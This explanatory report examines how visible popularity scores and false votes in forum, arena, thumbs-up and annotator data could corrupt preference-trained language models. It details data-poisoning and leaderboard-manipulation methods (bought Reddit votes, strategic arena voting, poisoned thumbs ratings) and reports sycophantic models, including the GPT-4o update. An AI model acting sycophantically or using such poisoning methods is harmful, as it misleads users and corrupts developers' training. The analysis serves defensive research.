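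One version of Music Lab found no social influence. According to Epstein and colleagues, Antenore and colleagues brought participants into a computer lab and offered them only ten songs. Participants had time to try every song, so they didn't need the counts to decide what to hear. This fits the idea that the counts in the original study worked by influencing which songs people heard. The supervised lab may also have made participants more attentive, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that distracted people online rely more on shortcuts.

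Epstein and colleagues' own experiment is the closest of these to rating the output of an image generator. They asked 549 people to vote for AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. In half of the 16 worlds, people could see the votes. The researchers measured how unequal the votes were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every picture has the same share of votes and approaches 1 when one picture has them all. In worlds that showed the pictures as a list, the coefficient was about 0.62 without visible votes and 0.70 with them.

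Visible votes also helped unusual tastes to take hold. Several worlds drifted towards underwater creatures with no eyes, nose or head, and in all of them people could see the votes. But popular pictures were also displayed at a larger size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of greater exposure from the effect of visible votes on people's judgement. It was also small, with little more than half of the 1,000 participants the team had planned for.

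### Awards from bots

All the experiments with false votes are more than a decade old, and people may have become warier since. The most recent field experiment on Reddit gives some reason to think so, but it tested awards, not votes. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave one-dollar badges to posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. The badges came from an account that either looked human or identified itself as a bot. A private message praised the user's logic, empathy or morals, or explained that the user had won a lottery. Including a control group, there were nine groups of about 270 people each.

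The awards didn't make people post more over the next 12 hours, and winners of a bot's lottery posted less than the control group. In one of the eight award groups, where a human-looking account praised the user's morals, later posts and comments attracted more votes than those of the control group. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and Oda and colleagues note that it disappears when they correct for multiple comparisons.

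This is weak evidence about the judgement effect because the team assessed the awards by what recipients did next and how others responded to their later contributions. Other users could see the badge on the original post, but the reported results don't show whether it changed their votes there. Oda and colleagues speculate that awards, upvotes and likes may be losing their influence as people trust online activity less. The results are consistent with that, but the team also mentions other explanations, such as Reddit's changes to its award system and a sample too small to detect a weak effect.

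### Could a score carry plainly bad content?

Exposure can keep a bad item on top even if nobody misjudges it. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, modelled a site like Music Lab in which popularity affects what people try but not what they think of it. The chance that item i gets the next download is

v_i · a_i · q_i / Σ_j v_j · a_j · q_j.

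Here v is the visibility of the item's place in the list, a is its initial appeal plus its downloads so far, and q is the share of people who download it after trying it. An item's lead over another grows if its v · q is larger than the other's.

In one of their examples, the top place has a visibility of 0.7, the second 0.2 and the third 0.01. Suppose a bad song is at the top and a good song, which 80% of listeners would download, is second. The good song's v · q is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The bad song stays ahead if more than about 23% of listeners would download it, since 0.7 × 0.23 is also about 0.16. If only 10% would, the good song eventually overtakes it. But if the good song is in third place, the bad song stays ahead even if only a little more than 1% would download it. So the more steeply attention falls down the list, the worse an item can be and still hold its place. This model has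 no downvotes, which would make it harder for a bad item to stay on top.

The judgement effect probably matters most when a choice is close. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible score adds an arbitrary 0.2 to the log-odds of choosing the output that carries it, whatever the pair. An output that would otherwise get 50% of the votes then gets about 55%, and one that would get 10% gets about 12%. To raise that 10% to 50%, the score would have to add 2.2, eleven times as much. A weak judgement effect could therefore change the result of many close contests, but a plainly bad output would still lose nearly every time.

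No experiment has measured this effect for preference comparisons. All the studies above counted downloads, votes or awards for single items. In a comparison, both outputs are on the screen, so popularity can't affect whether a rater sees them, as with Antenore and colleagues' ten songs. But a rater who has no opinion still has to pick one, and may rely on a visible score to do it. A Reddit user with no opinion about a post can skip voting, and Glenski and colleagues estimated that only 0.25% of the site's daily visitors vote on what they see.

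Dev and colleagues did use pairs, in a game called GuessTheKarma where players chose between two images from Reddit without seeing their scores. Across 400 pairs, the scores were poor predictors of which image people preferred. Votes on single items can evidently differ widely from what people choose side by side, but the game couldn't show whether visible scores would have changed those choices. The driving-game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did show scores next to pairs, but those scores weren't other people's votes.

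## Which preference data come from people who can see what is popular?

Of the four main sources of preference data, only forum votes come from people who can see a tally of earlier votes while they decide. Visitors to a chatbot arena don't know which models they are judging, and neither paid annotators nor users who click thumbs up or down in a chat product see a tally. The popularity loop from review sites therefore applies directly only to forum votes, although the other three sources have other weaknesses.

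| Source | What the voter sees of earlier votes | How earlier votes affect what people judge | Who picks the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | A score, and often an order based on it | Popular posts and comments get more readers | Any user |
| Arena votes | Nothing about the two replies, but a public leaderboard ranks the models | The site can use past results to decide which models to pair | The voter |
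| Thumbs in a chat product | Nothing | Only through retraining | The user |
| Paid annotators | Nothing | Only through retraining | Usually the developer |

### How a forum vote becomes a comparison

Reddit users vote on individual comments, so a developer who wants pairs of comments has to construct them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 such pairs from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each record holds a question, two direct replies and a label showing which reply users preferred. A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

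Simply picking the higher score would be misleading, because older comments have had longer to collect votes. Suppose one reply appears at nine in the morning and reaches 40 points, and another appears at noon and reaches 25. The first may be better, or it may just be three hours older, so SHP leaves this pair out. If the noon reply had reached 45 points, SHP would include the pair and label that reply as preferred, because it won despite having less time. (One line on the dataset's page gives the rule the wrong way round, but the explanation and the descriptions of the data fields both require the preferred comment to be the later one.)

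The rule corrects for a comment's age but not for the effect of early upvotes. If somebody upvotes the noon reply within minutes, it may climb above older replies, and people who arrive later will read it sooner and see a higher score. The rule accounts for how long each comment was available, but not for how many people read it. The Stanford team acknowledge part of this problem. They note that public scores influence voters, and warn that SHP's labels may differ from what users would choose without seeing the scores.

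Popularity also affected which questions and replies entered the dataset. The team started from each community's 1,000 highest-scoring posts and used Reddit's search to find similar ones. They kept only posts with at least 10 points and comments with at least 2. A comment starts at 1, so a good reply that an early downvote buries may never reach 2 and would then be missing from SHP. In the Reddit experiments described earlier, false downvotes hurt comments far more reliably than false upvotes helped them, so good replies may be lost this way more often than other replies gain undeserved success.

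### What bought votes could do

SHP includes a pair of comments if the later one has the higher score and excludes it otherwise, so the later comment is the only possible winner. An attacker who casts false votes can therefore add or delete comparisons but can't reverse a label.

| | On the later comment | On the earlier comment |
|---|---|---|
| False upvotes | Add comparisons that it wins | Delete comparisons that it lost |
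| False downvotes | Delete comparisons that it won | Add comparisons that it loses |

Buying upvotes for one late comment can add several comparisons cheaply, because the comment competes with every earlier reply to the same post. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from SHP in which four replies to a question about sugar in recipes have scores of 101, 15, 14 and 9. Suppose an attacker posts a fifth reply that would earn 2 points without bought upvotes. It would win no comparisons. Eight bought upvotes would give it one win and 14 would give it three, but beating the top reply would take 100.

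Quiet threads take even fewer votes to manipulate. If nine earlier replies all have 2 points, one bought vote raises a late reply from 2 to 3 and creates nine comparisons in its favour, whereas a dishonest crowdworker gets only one comparison per false answer. The Stanford team recommend training only on pairs where one score is at least twice the other, and taking no more than about five pairs from each post. With both precautions, the attacker would need two votes to gain about five comparisons.

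Nine comparisons are only about 0.002% of SHP. Nobody can attack the existing dataset this way, because it contains only posts from before 2023, but the arithmetic matters for anyone who collects new votes by the same method. An attacker would also have to guess which threads the developer will collect, which is easier if the developer favors high-scoring posts.

### Training on the size of the win

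An ordinary comparison records who won but not by how much, so a win by 101 points to 9 counts the same as a win by 15 to 14. Cho and colleagues' method, Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO), replaces the fixed label with an estimate of the probability that people prefer the first reply:

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two replies' vote counts, and c is a constant that pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when there are few votes. With c set to 1, the estimate is 0.91 for votes of 101 to 9, 0.60 for 14 to 9 and 0.52 for 15 to 14. Training then uses these probabilities as targets instead of treating the reply with more votes as certain to be better.

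On SHP, adding vote counts to DPO helped LLaMA 7B much more than Pythia 2.8B. LLaMA 7B trained with standard DPO beat its starting model in 42% of comparisons on SHP questions, and the version trained with vote counts did so in 52%. For Pythia 2.8B, the figures were 52.9% and 53.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Cho and colleagues didn't test an attack, but their formula implies that using vote counts would weaken some attacks and strengthen others. If a bought vote turns a tie into a 15 to 14 win, the comparison's target is only 0.52, so the model learns almost nothing from it. But if an early boost attracts enough later votes to turn a comment's honest 15 to 9 win over a rival into 101 to 9, the vote-based target rises from 0.62 to 0.91, while the ordinary label stays the same.

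The formula also treats votes as independent judgements. If many of those 101 voters followed the score, their votes are weaker evidence than 101 independent ones, and the estimate should be closer to 50%. A larger c would move it closer, but it would also do this for pairs where nobody followed the score.

### Upvotes in newer datasets

Researchers still build preference datasets from public votes. *SHP-2*, Stanford NLP's successor to SHP, has more than a million pairs and adds data from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *CreativePreferences*, a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, including about 76 million votes on jokes from Reddit and 5.7 million votes on short stories.

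Spangher and colleagues tried to remove influences unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when somebody posted a text. They measured predictions with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen liked text above a randomly chosen disliked one, where 0.5 is guessing. For upvotes on stories, controlling for 70 such features lowered their best model's AUC from 0.79 to 0.74. About a sixth of its advantage over guessing therefore came from features that the researchers judged irrelevant to quality.

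Luck is unrelated to a story's text, so this kind of cleaning can't find a lucky first vote. This also limits the harm luck does to a reward model, because random boosts partly cancel out, as careless mistakes do. An attacker would instead boost stories that share some feature, which the reward model could learn to favour.

Such an attack would also be hard to catch by checking votes against written criteria. Spangher and colleagues found that criteria people can put into words accounted for only 57% of the predictable preference in crowd-rated stories, but all of it in editors' best-of lists.

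Votes can also be used to evaluate models. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (Ling, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method made a version of Llama 3 more creative. Part of the evidence is that the modified model's stories beat the original's 88% of the time when judged by LitBench, a model that predicts which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit. Academic citation counts are also public, and *IdeaReward* (2026) used them to build some of the 19,670 pairs for a reward model that scores research ideas.

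Most of these uses concern helpfulness or taste. The Stanford team warn that SHP is not meant for reducing harm, because they chose communities with rules against abuse and left out the toxic content a model would need to learn from. Researchers at Google used SHP to train a reward model for helpfulness, which reached 83% accuracy, and used individual raters' judgements from Anthropic to train a separate one for harmlessness (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024).

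One exception is *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026), which used votes from r/SuicideWatch, a support community on Reddit, to train a model to draft replies to people in crisis, for whom bad advice could be fatal. It treated comments in the top 2% by score as preferred and comments in the bottom 15% as rejected, with a gap of at least 15 points. Because of the gap, no comment can win by a single bought vote. But choosing by score does not remove the advantage of older comments, and it favours comments whose early votes attracted more votes.

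Kim and colleagues then hired crowdworkers to rate replies one at a time on five qualities, including safety, and used the ratings for a second round of training. On average, the crowdworkers rated the original Reddit comments 3.15 for safety and the replies of the model trained on votes 4.47. The difference doesn't show that the votes taught the model to be safe, because it started as an instruction-following model, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which Kim and colleagues hadn't trained on the votes, scored 4.52.

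### Arenas hide the names but publish the ranking

Visitors to a chatbot arena choose between replies from two unnamed models, and the site publishes the resulting ranking. A visitor may know which model is in first place, but can't favour it without recognising its writing. Popularity should therefore have only a weak effect on ordinary voters' judgements, although none of these studies measured it.

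Earlier votes can still influence which models people see. According to Min and colleagues, the arena chooses each pair with probabilities that depend on the votes so far. In a public sample of about 100,000 votes, one model appeared in 14,000 contests and no other in more than about 10,000.

The leaderboard mainly helps attackers. In Min and colleagues' simulations, the attacker first uses a classifier to guess which models wrote the two replies. One version of the attack then needs only the public leaderboard scores. The attacker estimates how each possible vote would change the two models' scores, and picks the vote that most improves the target's predicted chances of beating them. Using about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models, the team found that a few hundred rigged votes could raise a target's rank. They cite earlier work in which an attacker who rigged only comparisons that included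 the target needed more than 10,000 interactions to gain one place.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on the sample of 100,000 votes, which covers 55 models. They let the attacker add up to 10,000 votes. Two of the methods need no false votes.

| Method | What the attacker does | Any false votes? | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes for the target, or for whichever choice between two rivals helps it most | Yes | 15–20 places |
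| Strategic prompting | Asks questions that suit the target | No | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of a model that the target beats more easily than its rivals do | No | 15 places |
| Prompting and nomination together | Both of the above | No | 45 places |

One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the simulated attacker added contests in Hungarian, a language it handled well compared with its rivals. This is an extreme case, since only nine models moved more than ten places under the combined attack.

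Moving a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, or fewer than 2,000, which is a far larger share than a few hundred in 1.7 million. The difference may arise because the score gaps between places on a leaderboard vary. Fleisig and colleagues found that strategic voting promoted a model most easily when many others had slightly higher scores, so a small increase could move it past several of them. They also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the arena. On a leaderboard with 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000.

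### A damaged leaderboard is not a damaged reward model

None of this shows how many votes it would take to corrupt a reward model trained on arena data, because a reward model scores single replies rather than whole models. The difference matters because anyone can download the sample that Fleisig and colleagues used and train a reward model on it.

Strategic prompting could make a ranking badly wrong while doing little harm to a reward model. The extra votes in Hungarian are honest judgements of Hungarian replies, so they would give the reward model additional accurate data on a narrow subject. Strategic nomination would add honest judgements of replies that resemble ones already in the data. The leaderboard goes wrong even though the votes are honest, because it averages over a distorted mix of contests.

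Strategic voting creates false comparisons, but spreads them across unrelated prompts. The attacker votes according to which model wrote each answer, so the false votes might favour a bad poem in one contest and a wrong sum in the next. A reward model could learn to score the target model's style highly, if that style is recognisable, but would be unlikely to learn to favour a particular kind of dangerous output. Scattered errors can still do damage. Wang and colleagues made an assistant less safe by flipping comparisons at random, but they flipped 5% of a dataset about safety.

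An attacker can corrupt a reward model without knowing which models wrote the replies. They can ask many questions about one subject and vote for the worse reply whenever the two differ in the way they want to exploit. These votes would help and hurt different models more or less at random, so they might barely move the leaderboard. Hiding the models' names makes the ranking harder to rig but doesn't prevent this attack, and a stable leaderboard doesn't show that the votes are safe to train on.

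### Thumbs in a chat product

Users who rate a chatbot's reply with a thumbs up or down don't see a count of other people's ratings, so neither the exposure effect nor the judgement effect can operate through a visible score. But users choose the subject and can return to it as often as the product allows.

Hillel and colleagues tested what such a user could achieve, mostly on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. To get an upper bound, they first tested a privileged attacker who inserts false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. With 200 false examples among 2,000, the model picked the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers.

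With the same number of examples, the random-choice trick described earlier, which is open to ordinary users, gave much weaker results.

| False content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Mostly unchanged |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Mostly unchanged |
| Insecure computer code | – | 53% | 60% |

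For the two kinds of false fact, the model usually went back to its old answers when it had to write a response itself. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were false, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model already knew how to write it and only had to be trained to prefer it. This fits the earlier explanation that preference training strengthens behaviour a model already shows.

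The attack's effect also depended on the training method. Most of these results come from KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, the figures were about 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. The multiple-choice figure is much closer to the original 5% than to 51%, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

One of their experiments bears on a question the reward-model studies left open, which is whether the number of false examples matters more than their share. They kept the number of false examples fixed and added honest ones. With 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. They conclude that success depends mainly on the number of false examples. But the honest examples came from a general-purpose dataset, and probably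 few of them were related to the false claim. The result therefore also fits the view that an attacker has to outweigh only the honest data on the same subject. In a real product, other users might ask about that subject and vote the false answer down.

### When honest thumbs went wrong

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can distort a model's behaviour even without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

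OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its later, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

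The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and introduced fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the ratings.

The tests before release didn't stop the update either. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but the company gave more weight to a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was relying on users' approval to check a model trained partly on users' approval. A coordinated group could in principle corrupt both the training signal and the check, although it would have to be among the few users chosen for the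 trial.

The episode is the clearest real case of something like the retraining effect. Users rewarded agreeable replies, the new model produced more of them, and the users in the trial liked those too. This didn't require anyone to see a score. The episode doesn't show that a small group could have the same effect, because the pressure came from many people with similar tastes.

### Paid annotators working alone

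A paid annotator usually receives a prompt and some replies from the developer, with no record of what anyone else chose. The Stanford team draw this contrast when they call SHP's labels collective and those in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset individual. Without a visible score, one dishonest annotator can't influence the others' choices, so the damage is limited to that person's own labels until the developer trains a model on them.

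After that, the retraining effect can begin. Lambert says that preference training works better when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related model, and that early versions of Claude and Llama 2 were trained in several stages. If false labels in one round make the model give a certain kind of reply more often, annotators will see more of it in the next round, and honest ones would have more chances to reject it. Another round could therefore correct the damage instead of adding to it.

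### What developers disclose

Developers say little about how much they rely on each source. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, but didn't say how much weight it gave them. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on pairwise human preference data. Those data could include forum votes, arena votes or paid judgements, so readers can't tell whether the people making the comparisons could see a score.

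A growing share of labels may not come from people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), Afzali, Jeon and Brbić trained a small model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and had it label the rest. Using these labels, with more weight on the confident ones, produced better results than using all the human labels. Such an AI annotator is not given popularity scores, but it learns from the labels of people who may have seen them. If the human sample contained a consistent bias from herding or an attacker, the small model could copy it into the other 70%.

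## Would popularity concentrate the damage on unsafe outputs?

Displayed popularity probably doesn't concentrate the damage on unsafe outputs, at least those that most voters recognise as harmful. No known study has combined visible popularity, false comparisons and a measure of safety, so this answer relies on examining each effect separately. Visible votes should matter most in close contests, and plainly dangerous answers are rarely in close contests. The main exceptions are answers whose harm voters can't see and unsafe answers that voters like.

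Fujisaki and Yang's simulation gives some support to the idea that popularity favours unsafe outputs. In it, a sparse attack raised the worst item more reliably than it lowered the best one, and the same might happen to unsafe outputs if they are the worst items in a preference dataset. But many voters will actively reject a dangerous answer, whereas a two-star item is only disappointing. Also, of the main sources of preference data, only forum votes are cast by people who can see a tally.

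### Adding popularity to the Bradley–Terry model

In the Bradley–Terry model, only the two scores affect a voter's choice. A simple way to include the judgement effect is to add a term for the votes so far:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (r_A − r_B) + g · m.

P is the chance that the next voter picks A, and g is the strength of popularity's influence. A's current lead, m, runs from −1 (every vote went to B) to 1 (every vote went to A). If A has 55 votes and B has 45, m is 0.1. The formula is an illustration that nobody has fitted to real comparisons.

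As votes accumulate, the lead moves towards a level that new votes no longer change:

m = tanh(((r_A − r_B) + g · m) / 2).

The tanh function converts log-odds into a lead. Log-odds of 2, for example, mean that 88% of voters choose A and 12% choose B, a lead of 0.76.

Suppose people like two outputs equally, and false early votes put A ahead by 55 to 45. If g is 1, the next voters split about 52.5 to 47.5, and the lead gradually disappears. If g is 3, they split about 57 to 43, and the lead grows until it settles near 93 to 7. The lead lasts only if g is above 2. In that case, false votes can give a lasting win to an output that honest people like no better than its rival.

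If honest raters reject an unsafe output by 88 to 12, its gap starts at −2, which raises the dividing line to about 5.2. The table gives the dividing line for other verdicts, and its last column shows how much a unanimous tally would have to multiply the odds of choosing the promoted output.

| Honest verdict | Reward gap | g needed for lock-in | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 2.0 | 7 |
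| 55–45 against | −0.2 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 60–40 against | −0.4 | 3.0 | 20 |
| 75–25 against | −1.1 | 4.0 | 57 |
| 88–12 against | −2.0 | 5.2 | 190 |
| 99–1 against | −4.6 | 8.3 | 4,200 |

A g of 5.2 would be extraordinarily large, since a unanimous tally would then raise a voter's chance of choosing the unsafe output from 12% to 96%. Even at g = 6, the attackers would need a large early lead, because the unsafe output has to hold about three-quarters of the votes before its lead starts to sustain itself. They could easily reach that share when only two people have voted, but it would be hard once fifty have.

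Even a g of 2 looks high. At that value, an indifferent voter would follow a unanimous tally 88% of the time, and none of the experiments on visible votes found an effect close to that. Music Lab, where the counts barely affected whether listeners downloaded a song, suggests a value near zero. On the news site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, readers tended to correct false downvotes, so no single value of g could describe their behaviour. Comparisons might produce a larger g than either site, since a rater with no opinion still has to choose.

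*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) suggests one way to measure herding. The measure divides the chance that the next vote agrees with the majority by the chance that it disagrees, then averages this ratio over all votes. A ratio of 7.4 would correspond to g = 2 if voters were otherwise indifferent and every earlier vote had gone the same way. But a good answer can also win many honest votes in a row, so a high ratio doesn't prove herding.

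### Below the threshold

Popularity can help an attacker even when it is too weak to lock anything in. Suppose attackers cast 5% of the votes on a pair, always for the same output, and g is 1. Solving the formula with their votes included gives these long-run shares for the promoted output.

| | No attack | 5% false votes |
|---|---|---|
| Equally liked, votes hidden | 50% | 52.5% |
| Equally liked, votes visible | 50% | 54.8% |
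| Unsafe, votes hidden | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| Unsafe, votes visible | 5.2% | 10.5% |

Visible votes nearly double the attack's effect on the equally liked pair, from 2.5 to 4.8 percentage points, but add less than one point for the unsafe output. They also help the honest majority, because later voters see that most people rejected the unsafe output and become more likely to reject it too. The unsafe output does worse with visible votes and an attack than with hidden votes and no attack.

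The comparison changes when measured in the log-odds that a reward model learns. The attack raises the unsafe output's score by about 0.4 when votes are hidden and 0.8 when they are visible, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for the equally liked output. Displaying popularity therefore amplifies an attack on a clear safety verdict. But the visible honest votes had already lowered the unsafe output's score by 0.9, which more than offsets the extra damage.

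### When voters miss the harm or like the answer

This reasoning assumes that voters reject unsafe outputs. If they can't see the harm, the vote may be close. Insecure code is the clearest example, because it can run well while leaving a program open to attack. Hillel and colleagues promoted such code using votes alone, and a voter who isn't a security expert might see little difference between it and a secure version.

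Some harm judgements also seem to depend on who is voting. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two preference datasets and removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also argue that people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. A visible score could be such a cue, though they didn't test one.

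Voters may also prefer the unsafe answer because the safe alternative is a refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. The study didn't test dangerous answers, so it shows that people dislike refusals but not that they would vote for harmful help.

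Less blunt safe answers may reduce the problem. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users most preferred partial compliance, where the model gives general information but leaves out actionable details. Reward models often ranked that approach last. Two of them, neither known to have been attacked, ranked full compliance first on a set of harmful requests, whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower.

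If voters favour an unsafe answer over a refusal by 62 to 38, a visible tally with g = 1 widens the margin to 72 to 28. The loop then pushes towards the unsafe output even without false votes, and attackers only have to strengthen it. Voters are more likely to favour the unsafe answer when they asked the question themselves. On a forum, the voters who can see the score are other readers, who have less reason to resent a refusal.

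### Attention brings honest votes too

Unsafe outputs might be vulnerable because a model that usually refuses dangerous requests produces few unsafe answers for honest people to judge and reject. *RAW* (2026) measured refusals in real chatbot conversations and found that most safety-tuned models refused more often as requests became riskier. In the riskiest tenth of requests, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the later GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%, and Anthropic's Claude Instant refused 85%.

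If a developer collected two independent replies to each of these requests, about 20% of pairs from the GPT-4 model would contain one refusal and one answer, compared with 49% from GPT-4 Turbo and 26% from Claude Instant. For a model that refused 99% of the time, the figure would be 2%. The real shares are probably lower because two replies to the same request tend to agree, and the answer in a mixed pair isn't always harmful. Mixed pairs are rarest for models that nearly always refuse and for those that hardly ever do.

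Thin coverage means that a few false votes could outweigh the honest ones, but also that attackers rarely come across an unsafe output to vote for. They can get around this by prompting the model for one, as Hillel and colleagues did with their random choices, or by writing one themselves on a forum.

If an unsafe output becomes popular, more honest people see it. They can correct its score, as in the earlier worked example, but only if they recognise the harm and the site lets them vote against it.

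Attention does less to protect a safe output that attackers have demoted, such as a warning about mixing cleaning products. The exposure effect may therefore do more harm by hiding good safety advice than by keeping a dangerous answer in view. A claim that popularity favours unsafe outputs should cover both harms, because a reward model trained to give the warning a low score will score any competing answer higher.

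Moderation limits how long a recognisably unsafe output can collect votes. If each viewer has a 2% chance of reporting it, the first report comes after 50 views on average. A popular output gets those views sooner, so if moderators remove it at the first report, popularity speeds up the removal without adding to the total exposure.

However, removing an output deletes the honest rejections along with the attackers' votes, so the dataset has fewer examples of what people don't want. SHP has the same limitation. Moderators are also no better than other readers at spotting harms that require expertise, so the outputs that remain are disproportionately those whose dangers are hard to see.

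### Does retraining build on the damage?

Retraining can multiply a small advantage or a small disadvantage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a loop in which people choose among a model's outputs and the developer trains the next model on the winners. When people choose between two outputs at a time, a rare kind of output doubles its share each round if it always wins, keeps its share if it wins half the time, and loses share if it wins less often.

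In the example where votes are visible and 5% of them are false, the equally liked output wins 54.8% of the time. As long as it stayed rare, its share would grow by about 10% each round and double in eight rounds. The unsafe output wins only 10.5% of the time, so it would lose almost four-fifths of its share each round. In this simple loop, retraining gives an attacker another reason to target close contests.

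Wei and Zhang derive a more general condition. Honest users' choices raise the average quality of the outputs, as those users judge it, and raise it more when quality varies widely. Attackers' choices raise or lower that average depending on the covariance between their preferences and those of honest users. If attackers tend to reward what honest users dislike, the covariance is negative and steady improvement is no longer guaranteed. Whether quality falls then depends on the attackers' share and on how strong each side's preferences are.

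One experiment used an image generator trained on ten kinds of picture, with artificial users who liked airplanes best. Each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and a reward model picked 25,000 for training. With honest labels, the generator made more and more airplanes. When attackers flipped a carefully chosen 20% of the comparisons, the generator came to favour the kinds users liked least, such as horses and ships. Flipping 20% at random did less damage, and the results varied widely from run to run.

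The experiment shows that retraining can turn a targeted attack into a lasting shift, and that a bad output can win. But a 20% attack is hardly sparse. The artificial users' dislike of ships also isn't much like people's rejection of dangerous advice, and nobody in the experiment saw a popularity score.

### Why the direction of the reward matters

RLHF doesn't simply copy the winners. It trains the model to seek high scores, which can make a small preference much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive exactly how much any behaviour changes under an idealised version of RLHF. Let p be the share of replies to a prompt that show the behaviour before training. Then

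change in share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.

M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among replies with the behaviour, M₀ is the same average among the others, and Z is the average over all replies. Here r is a reply's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The behaviour becomes more common only if M₁ is larger than M₀, so the reward model has to favour it. If the model almost never shows the behaviour, training has little to amplify, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

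The formula holds for unsafe replies as well as sycophantic ones. Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe, all of them score 2 points below the safe ones, and β is 1. Training reduces the unsafe share to 0.14%. If the votes are hidden and 5% are false, the gap narrows to 1.63 points and the share falls to 0.20%. Unsafe replies are therefore more common than they would be without the attack, but still rarer than before training. To make them more common than before training, attackers would have to get the reward model to score unsafe replies above safe ones.

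A few strong rejections of unsafe replies can prevent that. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits people's preferences, the average log-odds across pairs determine which kind of reply has the higher average reward. Suppose an unsafe kind of reply wins nine pairs by 60 to 40 and loses a tenth by 98 to 2. The nine wins add up to 3.6 in log-odds and the loss is −3.9, so the safe kind has the higher average reward despite losing most pairs. Popularity would have to create many mild wins to outweigh one unsafe answer that nearly everyone rejects.

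Sycophancy is different because many people don't reject it. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

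They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when people judge replies to their own prompts, since the rater may share the mistaken belief. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat product would be more prone to the problem than strangers' votes on a forum, even though only the forum shows a score. The preference for agreeable but harmful answers would then tend to occur where popularity isn't displayed.

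### A bias that grew and then shrank

Unwanted content can also spread because it appears in better-written replies. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor reply that didn't. In place of human raters, GPT-4.1 ranked four replies to each prompt, and the team used the best and worst as a comparison.

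Only the favoured reply mentioned "AI" in 41% of comparisons, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. In a survey with human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The raters had no reason to care about the word, but the comparisons didn't record why they preferred a reply. After RLHF, the share of replies that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to almost 100%.
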